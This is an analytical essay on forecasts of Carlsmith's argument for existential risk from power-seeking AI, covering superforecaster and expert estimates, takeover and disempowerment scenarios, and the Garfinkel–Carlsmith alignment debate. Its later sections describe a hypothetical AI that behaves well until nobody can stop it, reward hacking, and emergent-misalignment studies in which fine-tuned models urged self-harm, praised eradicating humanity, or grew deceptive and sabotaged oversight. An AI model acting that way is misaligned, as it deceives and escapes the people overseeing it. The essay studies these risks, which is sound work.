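The sales figures undermine some of the original doubts about Incentives. Anonymous 1 gave the premise 50% partly because demand for machine learning might slow down, but so far the opposite has happened. Carlsmith left a 20% chance that the premise is false, mostly because narrow, specialised systems might do the work instead of systems that plan. Customers are paying for agents that work through long tasks, which is evidence against that, at least in programming.

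Revenue is less useful as evidence of strategic awareness, the part of the definition that troubled Thorstad. A coding agent needs a good model of the software it is changing, but it can earn a lot of money without modelling what would happen if it gained power over people. Chatbot subscriptions are even weaker evidence, since many customers only want an answer to a question. Sales figures also don't show whether training gives agents strategic awareness that no customer asked for. Such awareness would count towards Incentives too.

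## Why do forecasters put the last three premises so low?

By May 2023 the superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about every premise up to and including Alignment Difficulty. Their lower overall estimate therefore comes entirely from the last three premises, High-Impact Failures, Disempowerment and Catastrophe. Carlsmith's figures for these are 2.6, 8 and 2.4 times theirs, a combined factor of about fifty.

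Carlsmith and the panel may disagree less than the panel's medians suggest, because those medians imply an overall risk of 0.2%, but the panel stated 1%. If Timelines, Incentives and Alignment Difficulty have a combined probability of 42%, an overall risk of 1% implies about 2.4% for the other three premises. Carlsmith's figures for those three multiply to 25%, which is about ten times the panel's probability, rather than the fifty times implied by its medians.

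Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had debated a related question, whether AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity or nearly everyone, and their teams wrote up the arguments on both sides. The Good Judgment panel consisted of different people answering a different question, so the write-ups are only a guide to what its members may have been thinking. The members' own answers from September 2022 help show which explanations fit.

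### Would people keep AI away from anything dangerous?

Many tournament participants expected people to be careful about what they let AI control. One team wrote that a human would always stay in the loop. Another saw no reason to put AI in charge of nuclear weapons. That team argued that nuclear warfare has built-in delays and faster decisions would help little, while a misread sensor could start a war. Optimists also expected governments to regulate AI once it became a visible risk. Others replied that people would hand over control for efficiency and convenience, and that armed forces already want to respond faster to a suspected nuclear attack.

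Carlsmith, who gave High-Impact Failures 65%, worried more about careless or competing developers, while the panel seems to have given more weight to caution. It is hard to change how someone weighs these by argument.

The panel's self-described AI experts were the more doubtful about this premise, as their September medians show:

| Premise | Ten AI experts | Eleven generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Difficulty | 65% | 40% |
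| High-Impact Failures | 13.5% | 40% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 10% |
| Catastrophe | 20% | 95% |

The experts thought alignment would be harder than the generalists did, yet their probability of a trillion-dollar failure was about a third of the generalists'. Four of the ten experts put it at 2% or less. So the low figures for High-Impact Failures did not come mainly from people who thought AI would be easy to align. Someone could hold both views if they expected developers to notice unsafe systems and keep them out of important roles, but the numbers don't show whether this was the experts' reason.

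### Would a smaller disaster prompt a correction?

Warning shots could lower two of the estimates. People might learn from a small failure how to prevent a trillion-dollar one, and a trillion-dollar failure might frighten governments into acting while they still could.

Forecasters were still using this argument in 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its LEAP panel about major risks from AI from 19 May to 10 June, in the panel's ninth wave. It reports that some panelists expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity.

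They also thought a warning event was likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happened at all, was as likely as not to happen by 2035, which implies roughly a one-in-three chance of one by then.

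It is less clear that people would learn the right lesson from such a disaster. Panelists most often expected it to come from AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and next most often from accidents with military systems. None of these requires an AI system to seek power. If faulty AI-written code blacked out a region, engineers could fix the code and regulators could demand better testing without anyone learning whether a more capable system would resist being switched off.

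The 70% on the LEAP question doesn't contradict the earlier panel's 25% for High-Impact Failures, because the LEAP question counts damage from any kind of AI failure and sets the threshold at $100 billion. The High-Impact Failures premise requires $1 trillion of damage from misaligned power-seeking.

LEAP's experts still thought the harm was very unlikely to grow, giving a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2050. Such a catastrophe would also count as a harm event, so dividing 2% by 62% gives a roughly 3% chance that a world with a serious AI disaster by 2050 also has a catastrophic one. Dividing one median by another is imprecise, and the earlier panel forecast different events. But like that panel, which gave 5% for Disempowerment, LEAP's experts thought people would nearly always contain the damage.

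Forecasters had some grounds for expecting governments to act. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension didn't meet the question's criteria, because Anthropic had already released both models.

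Carlsmith doubted whether the response would be sufficient. Restricting one product in one jurisdiction is compatible with his 2022 guess that the world would carry on regardless, because it falls far short of the worldwide halt that might be necessary if nobody knew how to align the systems.

### Could AI take power from nearly everyone, permanently?

The tournament teams' most common argument against extinction was the logistical difficulty of killing nearly everyone. The tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people surviving, but about two million people live in the Sahara and some ten thousand belong to tribes with no outside contact. Participants doubted that AI would bother to search every island and jungle village. One team compared remote peoples to raccoons, arguing that an AI system would have no reason to exterminate either because neither threatens it.

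This is a strong argument against extinction but a weak one against disempowerment. If AI systems controlled the world's industry, armies and communications, a village in Papua New Guinea could survive untouched, but its inhabitants would still have no say in humanity's future. One team even suggested that AI systems which involved themselves in human affairs would be more likely to control people than to destroy them, because people could be useful. If that is right, forecasters should lower their estimates for extinction and raise their estimates for disempowerment.

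The argument from military resistance carries over much better. An AI system that wanted to do without people would first need its own supply of chips, minerals and robots. While it was acquiring them, the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan would all have the means to attack it. Other participants expected AI systems to check one another, as Aschenbrenner had argued in his review. Disempowerment also has to be permanent, so the AI systems would have to defeat every later attempt to regain control. One team pointed to people's ingenuity and their record of adapting to massive changes.

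Carlsmith replied to Aschenbrenner that such defences only buy time if nobody can align APS systems, and that reply applies here too. Armies are also most useful against an enemy they have recognised. They would be much less useful if AI systems gained power by running profitable businesses and doing work that governments depended on, because governments would not want to attack their own suppliers.

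Neither the forecasters nor Carlsmith has a close precedent to cite. The forecasters can cite many failed attempts to dominate the world, but humans made all of them. Carlsmith could cite humanity's domination of chimpanzees, but people build AI systems and control their electricity supply, and chimpanzees never had that kind of power over humans.

### How much does the 2070 deadline explain?

Some of the panel's doubt may be about timing. An APS system built in 2065 would have only five years before Carlsmith's 2070 deadline to do a trillion dollars of damage and permanently disempower humanity. The panel gave AGI a 12% chance by 2043 and 40% by 2070, which implies a 70% chance that AGI arrives after 2043 if it arrives by 2070. AGI is a higher bar than an APS system, so these figures only roughly indicate how late the panel expected dangerous systems to appear.

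The survey that followed the 2022 tournament shows how much a longer period can matter. It asked participants to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070 and then to estimate the chance of human extinction by two later dates:

| Group | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction by 2200 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 3% |
| AI experts | 6% | 7% |

Extending the forecast period by a century tripled the superforecasters' estimate but hardly changed the experts'. The experts apparently thought that if AGI was going to kill everyone, it would probably do so within a few decades. In a later study by the same institute, even forecasters recruited as AI sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause severe harm, a much broader category than extinction, within the next thousand years.

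The deadline matters less on Carlsmith's view, because he expected a takeover to be fairly quick if it happened.

A related reason is doubt about how powerful the systems would be. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the tournament, guessed that about half of his group's disagreement over AI's impact this century was about how powerful AI would become. Carlsmith's definition of APS systems does not require human-level AI, so a forecaster can accept that APS systems will exist by 2070 and still expect them to be too weak to overpower anyone.

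Both doubts depend on dates, and forecasters now expect advanced AI sooner than they did. Someone who expected APS systems in 2055 gave them 15 years to disempower humanity before the deadline. If that person now expects them in 2030, the systems would have 40 years to do so and much longer to improve. Anyone who chose 5% largely because of the deadline should now give Disempowerment a higher probability, even if they still think people would defend themselves well. Forecasters who relied on armies or regulation have less reason to change their estimates, although faster progress would also give governments less time to prepare.

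### Why might disempowerment not be a catastrophe?

The gap between the AI experts and the generalists is widest on Catastrophe. In September 2022 the generalists' median was 95%, the same as Carlsmith's figure, while the AI experts' was 20%. The size of this gap is odd, because the premise is about how bad permanent disempowerment would be, and technical knowledge of AI helps little in judging that.

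Some of the experts may have read this premise as a forecast of whether the catastrophe would happen, because the survey's wording began "By 2070". Expert 9 gave Catastrophe 10% but put the overall risk at 15%. If the 10% were a conditional probability, the overall risk couldn't be higher than 10%, because it would be that 10% multiplied by the probability that the other five premises are all true. Expert 4 gave the last three premises 7%, 5% and 6%, and the overall risk 5%. Those answers make little sense as conditional probabilities but are roughly consistent if each is an estimate of the whole risk. Carlsmith had suspected a similar misreading by one of his twelve reviewers.

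Four of the AI experts gave Catastrophe 10% or less. Without them, the whole panel's September median would rise from about 75% to 95%, so the median depended heavily on a few people. Dropping people because they gave low answers would be a poor way to find the right figure, and some of the four may have meant what they wrote. But a similar misunderstanding could still have affected the May figure of 40%.

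There are also reasons to doubt the premise. Humans might live comfortably if AI systems kept them because they were useful, or left Earth for the much larger resources elsewhere. But a comfortable population can still lose its long-term potential. If people kept the Earth and AI systems took everything else, whether that was a catastrophe for humanity would depend on how much it matters that humans, rather than AI systems, shape the wider future, and on whether the systems did anything worthwhile with it.

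Carlsmith sees the last premise as largely a question of ethics, so he is reluctant to defer to the panel on it. That seems right, provided the forecasters understood the premise. Being good at predicting elections and wars doesn't make someone a better judge of what is valuable in humanity's future. But Carlsmith's own estimate of 95% has no special authority either.

### Forecasts of mass death in 2022 and 2026

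More recent forecasts mostly concern deaths rather than loss of control. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 12%. LEAP's panelists answered a similar question in 2026 under several assumptions about AI progress. The LEAP figures in the table that don't depend on such an assumption come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

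| Median forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | 0.01% | 2.13% |
| 2022 tournament, AI experts | 0.35% | 12% |
| LEAP 2026, experts | 0.3% | 5% |
| LEAP 2026, experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 2% |
| LEAP 2026, experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The experts thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe by 2100 five times as likely. Both optimists and pessimists said this was because society would have less time to adapt. In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two thirds of the risk of a catastrophe on this scale to AI.

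The fall from 12% in 2022 to 5% in 2026 may not mean that experts have become less worried, because the two figures come from different groups of experts. Of the 2022 tournament's experts, 42% had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a community in which concern about AI is common. The two groups also gave almost the same figures for 2030, although the LEAP experts were forecasting over about four and a half years and the tournament's experts over eight. This suggests that the LEAP experts saw more risk per year in the near term.

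Comparing the superforecasters' 2.13% with the 2% for slow progress, or the experts' 12% with the 10% for rapid progress, would also be misleading. The 2022 forecasts did not assume any particular speed, and the 2% came from experts, not superforecasters. The LEAP figures therefore don't show whether superforecasters have changed their 2.13% estimate.

Groups within the tournament already differed widely in their forecasts. The top fifth of experts at predicting other participants' forecasts gave a median probability of 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all the AI experts. People who are good at predicting others' answers may also have good judgement about the future, but nobody has shown this for forecasts 78 years ahead.

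Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views during four months of discussion. Despite their low estimates, the superforecasters gave the largest share to AI when asked how to spend an extra $10,000 on preventing existential risks.

None of these forecasts can substitute for an estimate of Disempowerment. A war or an engineered pandemic could kill a tenth of humanity and leave the survivors in charge, and Carlsmith's argument wouldn't cover such a catastrophe even if people had used AI to cause it. AI systems could also take permanent control without killing many people.

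### What can forecasts from language models add?

Researchers now ask language models for such forecasts too. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), Kauk used a question from a 2023 survey of AI researchers to ask 241 models for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This question is worded more like Carlsmith's argument than the LEAP question is, but it has no deadline.

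| | 241 language models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

The 241 models' answers were much closer together than the researchers', but they were not independent. The models learned from much of the same text, which includes published estimates of this risk, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk concludes that the answers plausibly reflect an average of what humans have written, shaped by how developers trained the models. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, but newer models did not.

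The Forecasting Research Institute launched a more elaborate system, the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, in September 2026. Every week, four leading models search the web, read sources and submit probabilities with short rationales. At the launch, their median probability of an AI catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity was 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, more than double the LEAP experts' 2% and 5%. The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

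Models now have a good record on ordinary forecasting questions. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat the best humans on them. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters finished ahead of a team of the ten best AI systems in a contest, but by a margin too small to distinguish from luck. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the matter, objects in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that some of the comparisons with superforecasters used different sets of questions.

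Even if AI clearly outperformed people on ordinary forecasting questions, Carlsmith's premises would remain in doubt. Every premise after Timelines is conditional, and Alexander lists conditional forecasts among the unusual types of question that researchers still have to test AI on. Neither AI nor people have a track record of forecasting events decades away.

The practical advantage of models is that researchers can easily ask them the same question every week. That could produce frequent re-estimates, but the institute chooses the highest-scoring models for its system, so the panel changes as new models come out. A rise in the median might reflect a new model on the panel rather than new evidence.

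### Has anyone re-estimated Disempowerment since 2023?

No group appears to have published a new probability for Disempowerment since the Good Judgment panel's 5% in May 2023. LEAP's ninth wave covers mass death, and its panelists did not assume that misaligned AI had already caused a trillion dollars of damage. The researchers whose answers Kauk used gave the combined chance of extinction or disempowerment, which also depends on every earlier step of the argument.

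The nearest candidate is a question about AI-enabled human disempowerment that the institute's automated system gives to models. But the models forecast the event as a whole, and the question began only in September 2026, so there is no earlier answer to compare with theirs.

The 5% estimate is therefore three and a half years old. Earlier expected dates for advanced AI have since weakened one of the main reasons for it, the argument from the 2070 deadline. The arguments about armies, rival AI systems and frightened governments remain largely untested because no AI system has yet done the kind of damage the premise assumes.

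## What exactly do people disagree about in the alignment premise?

Estimates for Alignment Difficulty cover almost the whole scale. The lowest reviewer estimate is Thorstad's 0.1%, and the superforecasters' first answers ranged from 5% to 100%. Some of this spread comes from different expectations about how AI systems will behave and about the people building them. The premise's wording also lets readers with the same beliefs give very different numbers.

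### Three phrases that leave room

Carlsmith's premise is that building a practically aligned APS system would be "much harder" than building one that isn't practically aligned but still looks attractive to deploy. This can be true even if alignment is entirely possible.

Carlsmith doesn't say how much harder "much harder" is. Suppose two engineers agree that a ten-year project would take twelve years if the system had to be safe. One thinks two extra years is a lot when a competitor is close behind, and gives the premise 90%. The other considers the delay a normal part of safety engineering and gives it 10%. Carlsmith argues that safety generally takes extra work. For example, it is easier to build a plane that can fly than one that flies reliably in many conditions. On that view, some gap is almost certain, and the estimate depends on how large a gap the reader takes "much harder" to mean.

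People's estimates of the premise also depend on when they expect APS systems to arrive. Carlsmith noted that fifty years is a long time for alignment research to make progress, but the premise assumes only that the systems become feasible before 2070. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* gave a 60% chance that somebody would build them by 2035, and thought a catastrophe would then be about as likely as not, partly because researchers would have had so little time. Two people who agree that alignment needs thirty years of work could still disagree about the premise because they expect the systems to arrive at different times.

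It is unclear who has to find a system "superficially attractive". A large company might reject one with a known 5% chance of turning on its users. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in cancelled orders, so companies have strong reasons to avoid such failures. But if one developer is enough, a reckless one might accept even serious flaws. Carlsmith expected that as more groups became able to build APS systems, some would be overconfident or unusually willing to take risks. Lifland added that people might deploy systems that aren't even superficially attractive, a possibility the premise leaves out.

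The word "practically" makes the answer depend on precautions. In Carlsmith's account, designers make the system's objectives safe for some range of inputs, and then they and others keep it from meeting any input outside that range. The wider that range is, the less they need to restrict the inputs. An APS system that is brilliant at one kind of medical research but poor at hacking and persuasion might have quite bad goals and still never find an opportunity to seek power. A reader who expects developers to build mostly narrow systems like this, and to watch them closely, will give the premise a lower probability than one who expects versatile systems with little supervision. Carlsmith thought narrow systems might help, but he expected demand for versatile ones, and he pointed out that a narrow system is still dangerous if its speciality is designing viruses.

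The standard is also stricter than the word "practically" suggests, because a single lapse makes a system practically misaligned. A system with an independent one-in-a-million chance of misaligned power-seeking on each input has a 63% chance of at least one lapse over a million inputs. Readers who count every lapse should therefore find the premise much more likely than readers who ignore the trivial ones. Carlsmith acknowledged that some misaligned power-seeking is fairly harmless, such as a robot police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise obeys orders, but he set no minimum level of seriousness. Garfinkel, who gave the premise 15%, said he was assuming one.

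### Experts, generalists and the next premise

In September 2022, the superforecasters who described themselves as AI experts gave Alignment Difficulty a higher median than the generalists did. Carlsmith published the individual answers with *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Six of the ten experts thought the premise more likely than not, compared with one of the ten generalists who answered. The lowest answer from an expert was 37.5%, while four generalists gave 20% or less.

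Some of this difference may come from where people drew the line between Alignment Difficulty and High-Impact Failures. Someone who counts minor lapses as misaligned power-seeking will give Alignment Difficulty a high figure and High-Impact Failures a low one, because minor lapses rarely do a trillion dollars of damage. Someone who counts only serious cases will do the reverse. Multiplying each person's two answers removes this effect:

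| Median in September 2022 | Alignment Difficulty | High-Impact Failures | Each person's two answers multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 65% | 13.5% | 9.5% |
| Generalists | 40% | 40% | 11% |

The gap between the two groups almost disappears when they estimate the chance that alignment will be much harder and the resulting failures will be very costly, both assuming that people can build APS systems and have strong incentives to. The experts may just have read the alignment premise more broadly, but with about ten people in each group, a real disagreement is still possible.

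The reviewers who worked most closely on AI or AI safety tended to give high figures. Soares, Anonymous 1, Kokotajlo and Nanda all gave 70% or more, while the four philosophers ranged from 0.1% to 65%. This pattern is weak evidence about who is right, because technical experience might teach people that alignment is hard, but people also go into AI safety because they already think so. Carlsmith had a similar worry about himself, since most of the people he discussed these questions with were heavily selected for being concerned.

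### Would a flawed system seek power?

Garfinkel called Alignment Difficulty his most important disagreement with Carlsmith, and he found the case for instrumental convergence the least convincing part of Carlsmith's report. Carlsmith's version is that if an APS system is less than fully aligned and makes plans in pursuit of faulty objectives, people should by default expect it to seek power in unintended ways on some inputs.

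Garfinkel accepted a more abstract version, that for the vast majority of the possible sets of goals a system could have, the best plan includes some harmful way of gaining power. He didn't think this showed much about the systems developers would train, and he used a toy car to explain why. The car first chooses whether to turn on its engine. Leaving it off allows only one possible future, while turning it on opens up a huge number of routes, so nearly every possible goal favours turning it on. Yet if people give the car negative feedback whenever it starts the engine, it will soon learn to leave the engine off. Giving the car a finer choice of speeds would multiply the possible routes without making this any harder to learn.

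His second example was a planning system trained not to hurt anyone or use doors marked "FIRE EXIT". It saw only one such door in training, so in a new building it sometimes walks through other fire exits, but it still refuses to hurt anyone. Such a system is misaligned without seeking power. Carlsmith found the example useful and conceded that he needed to be clearer about this. A system that has learned a rule too narrowly seems to have less reason to gain power than one pursuing the wrong outcome.

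Garfinkel also asked whether an AI system that kills everyone is more like a plane that crashes or trousers that explode, and he thought the question was open. Planes do crash by accident, and people had to work hard to make them safe. Anyone can make trousers explode by filling the pockets with gunpowder, but no sensible way of manufacturing trousers would make them explode by accident. Carlsmith thought the answer depends largely on whether instrumental convergence is true, and he agreed that things would look much better if it were false.

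Garfinkel had pointed out that a couch potato makes plans and understands how the world works, but has no interest in taking it over. Carlsmith's main reply was that apparently harmless goals may become dangerous in a more capable system. Even a couch potato, he said, would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars, and people who don't seek power may be refraining because it is hard to get. He asked whether developers could build a system as harmless as a couch potato that also beat humans at science, strategy and hacking. But he admitted that some excellent scientists are rather like couch potatoes outside their work, so it isn't hard to imagine making a system better at science without making it much more ambitious.

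Thorstad, who later wrote a paper against instrumental convergence, already shared Garfinkel's doubt about it in 2021. Levinstein also objected that humans aren't especially power-seeking. Yet the three gave the premise 0.1%, 15% and 65%. Showing that nobody has established instrumental convergence is a good reason to doubt it, but justifying a probability of one in a thousand also requires some positive reason to expect that APS systems *won't* seek power, or that developers will find it easy to stop them.

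### Could developers train the tendency away?

Garfinkel argued that human ambition is a weaker warning about AI than people often assume, because human evolution frequently rewarded violence. As he remembered, high-end estimates imply that the people who passed on their genes had committed an average of about 0.25 murders each. AI developers would almost never reward a system for murder, and might often reward it for letting people switch it off. Even after such a violent history, most people would refuse to disembowel an acquaintance with their bare hands to achieve a cherished goal. Garfinkel found it easy to imagine an AI system refusing just as firmly to disable its own off-switch.

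He also thought developers would notice if training went badly wrong. A helpful assistant and a successful world conqueror behave so differently that a system learning by trial and error would pass through many intermediate stages, including clumsy takeover attempts and small acts of violence. For the system to get that far, people would have to reward worse and worse behaviour for a long time.

Carlsmith agreed that training systems specifically not to seek power might work, and called it one of his main sources of optimism. He was less sure that this training would still work as systems became more capable. For example, a system that had learned never to kill people might freeze them instead. Developers also cannot penalise everything that resembles power-seeking, because they probably want AI systems to keep running and to learn useful new information.

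Carlsmith was more worried about rewarding good behaviour that came from bad reasoning. For example, an AI trained to do science might end up wanting to learn as much science as possible, even if that harmed people. If it understood its situation, it might realise that hurting anyone now would get it caught, and that it would learn more in the end by behaving well until nobody could stop it. It would then pass its tests, and every reward would strengthen the reasoning behind its behaviour. No one would see the clumsy intermediate stages that Garfinkel expected. Carlsmith conceded that this was quite a specific story, and said he would feel a lot better if he knew it would never happen.

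Garfinkel agreed that planning could add substantially to the risk, especially if it emerged without the developers realising, but he was unsure by how much and wanted a fuller analysis. He remarked that a Bond villain who had to learn world domination by trial and error, the way people learn to ride a bike, would almost certainly be caught first. A villain who can plan makes the early mistakes in his head. By the end of the exchange, the two men mostly disagreed about how likely AI systems are to form dangerous plans that developers can't detect.

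Testing can't easily settle that question. *Giving AIs safe motivations* calls the most fundamental problem "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers need an AI system to reject any catastrophic option it might have, but they can't safely test this by giving it a real one. The toy car is a poor comparison here because its trainers can let it start the engine a hundred times and correct it each time, whereas developers couldn't correct an AI system after it had taken over the world.

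### Can anyone build an APS system without understanding its goals?

Wallace gave the premise 30% for a different reason. He suspected that understanding an AI system's goals is closely connected with understanding how to build an APS system. If so, developers who can build one will already know much of what they need to align it, and a safe version won't be much harder to build than an unsafe one. He also doubted that people would teach AI systems their goals by anything as crude as training data.

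Carlsmith expected understanding of AI systems to lag behind their capabilities if developers continued to rely on machine learning. Developers choose a system's structure and training process, then search for a version that scores well, but they don't write its goals. In one of his examples, a system learns to solve mazes in which a green arrow always marks the exit. It may have learned to find the exit or to find green arrows, and developers can't tell which from its perfect score. They can train a larger version or start selling the system without knowing.

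The premise is also conditional, which complicates Wallace's position. He gave APS systems only a 10% chance of being feasible by 2070, but he had to assume they would be feasible to estimate this premise. If developers got there by finding a shortcut that works without much understanding of goals, his reason for optimism would no longer apply. Anonymous 1 raised a similar possibility, that developers may need better control over AI systems' decisions to make them more capable, but still gave the premise 80%.

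### How much depends on the developers?

Technical arguments explain the low estimates better than the high ones. Kokotajlo and Lifland each gave the premise 75%, Nanda 70% and Levinstein 65%, and the objections Carlsmith recorded from them are mostly about people. Kokotajlo expected alignment to be difficult and doubted that civilisation would respond adequately. Nanda thought Carlsmith had treated developers too much like rational agents weighing costs and benefits, and paid too little attention to their biases. Lifland stressed the number of separate developers, as he did for the Disempowerment premise.

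Soares went furthest, expecting such incompetence that humanity would probably fail even if alignment turned out not to be all that hard. Suppose, for example, that two people agree there is a 20% chance that alignment is easy, a 50% chance that it is moderately hard and a 30% chance that it is extremely hard. One expects developers to solve a moderately hard problem before they deploy anything, so she counts only the extremely hard case and answers 30%. The other expects them to rush, so he adds the moderate case and answers 80%. These happen to be Wallace's and Anonymous 1's figures, and in this example the whole gap comes from opinions about developers.

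Strictly, the premise is about how hard the two tasks are, not whether developers do the harder one. But the questionnaire made it easy to combine the two questions. It summarised Carlsmith's case that alignment could be difficult, then his case that people might deploy misaligned systems anyway, before asking for a single probability for Alignment Difficulty. The superforecasters answered a very similar survey. A high probability from either group could therefore reflect a belief that alignment is technically hard, that developers are careless, or both.

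Carlsmith worried that an AI developer might cut safety to keep up with a rival, which would push the rival to do the same. But he noted that drug companies also compete fiercely to be first without abandoning safety, perhaps because regulation, legal liability and the market prevent it.

He also compared APS systems to genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans. Scientists at first keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food for solving intellectual puzzles. The more useful the chimpanzees are, the harder it becomes to keep them there. Garfinkel especially liked this analogy, and said Carlsmith's account of why people might use systems they *know* to be misaligned had changed his views more than any other part of the report.

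He still gave the premise only 15%, because his main doubt was whether the systems would seek power. Evidence about AI systems' behavior should therefore affect his estimate more than further examples of reckless companies. The reverse is nearly true for Soares, who would expect disaster even if the technical problem turned out to be fairly manageable.

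## Why has evidence from language models not settled the alignment premise?

When Carlsmith and his first reviewers argued about Alignment Difficulty in 2021, they had to imagine most of the AI systems they were discussing. Researchers can now experiment on capable language models, and AI companies publish reports of what their agents do wrong. Optimists and pessimists both cite this evidence, often the same studies. The superforecaster panel is the only group known to have re-estimated the premise, and it raised its estimate only from 50% to 58%. The panel finished in May 2023, before most of the evidence existed.

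### Do models already understand what people want?

In a well-known example from Stuart Russell, somebody asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. The system reads all the medical literature within hours, and within weeks it has given every living person tumours, because that is the fastest way to test millions of compounds. The example assumes that designers must spell out everything they care about, and that the system will ignore whatever they leave out.

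Language models cast doubt on that assumption. From vast amounts of human writing, they learn what people usually mean by an instruction, including its unstated limits. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini made this argument in 2023. As Thorstad describes it, language models consistently show a high degree of moral understanding, which makes them much less prone to exploit a badly specified goal. Designers could therefore give an instruction in English and rely on the system to infer what it leaves out, without having to turn morality into a formula.

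Thorstad tried Russell's example on GPT-4o, which he called far from the best model. He asked it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it answered no, on the grounds that its goal would be to save lives and end suffering, not to cause unnecessary harm. The instruction was the same careless one as in Russell's story, but the answer reflected other values as well.

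Thorstad made a similar argument about goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that works in training but fails elsewhere. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys also came to value the keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. He pointed out that many such examples involve very simple systems. Any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake, and he expects these errors to become rarer as systems grow more capable and meet a wider range of situations.

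Thorstad accepts that AI systems will be misaligned to some degree. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A system would disempower humanity only if it cared far too little about human disempowerment, or so much about something else that it considered the loss worthwhile. He thinks critics have shown that small flaws are likely and then assumed that catastrophic ones are too.

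That is a strong reply to Russell's story. But someone could agree that catastrophic misalignment is unlikely and still give Alignment Difficulty a high probability, because even minor power-seeking counts against practical alignment.

### Does understanding a value make a model act on it?

Pessimists can accept that models understand morality but doubt that training makes them care about it, because developers can only reward behaviour that looks good to them. Thorstad himself mentions an agent that put a bucket over its head so that it could not see any tomatoes, because researchers had rewarded it for minimising the number that were visibly unwatered.

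Carlsmith's imaginary science AI, which behaves well only until nobody can stop it, would also have passed Thorstad's test, because it would have known which answer people wanted to hear. GPT-4o's reply is good evidence that it can recognise a monstrous plan, but much weaker evidence about what a more powerful system would do if it were actually running the research.

The most discussed experiment on this subject also used GPT-4o. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code. Afterwards it gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as telling users to electrocute themselves and arguing for eradicating humanity. They called this effect emergent misalignment. This small amount of training changed how GPT-4o behaved, but presumably did not remove its knowledge of what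 is harmful.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) then tested how general the effect was. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. They then tested each copy on 44 prompts meant to reveal malicious or unethical behaviour. Wrong answers in every field produced broad misalignment, and correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy fine-tuned only on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

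Wang and colleagues got a similar result from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives a score for each. They gave o3-mini, a reasoning model, higher scores for inaccurate answers, and it became misaligned in many of the domains they tested. This is more worrying than the fine-tuning result, because the scores alone were enough to cause misalignment, without any examples of malicious answers. They suggest that training may have drawn on a representation already present in the model. Inside GPT-4o, they found a pattern of activity associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned copies.

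One of their tests, which was closer to ordinary development, used models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks to get a higher score. These models did not become broadly misaligned, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

### Can optimists explain emergent misalignment?

Optimists can point out that the researchers deliberately rewarded bad answers, which few developers would do, and that models trained on good answers stayed aligned. Wang and colleagues found that 200 benign examples completely suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. The spread of bad behaviour may even be encouraging. If bad advice about cars makes a model worse in general, the model must somehow connect different kinds of bad behaviour, so good behaviour might spread the same way.

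Pessimists can reply that developers accidentally reward bad behaviour whenever a wrong or dishonest answer fools the grader. They can also question whether 200 examples removed the problem or only hid it.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) complicates both readings. It reports that models gave misaligned answers between 16.67% and 35% of the time after fine-tuning on bad data, and rarely after fine-tuning on good data. The effect is therefore real, but even in the models trained on bad data, most answers were not misaligned.

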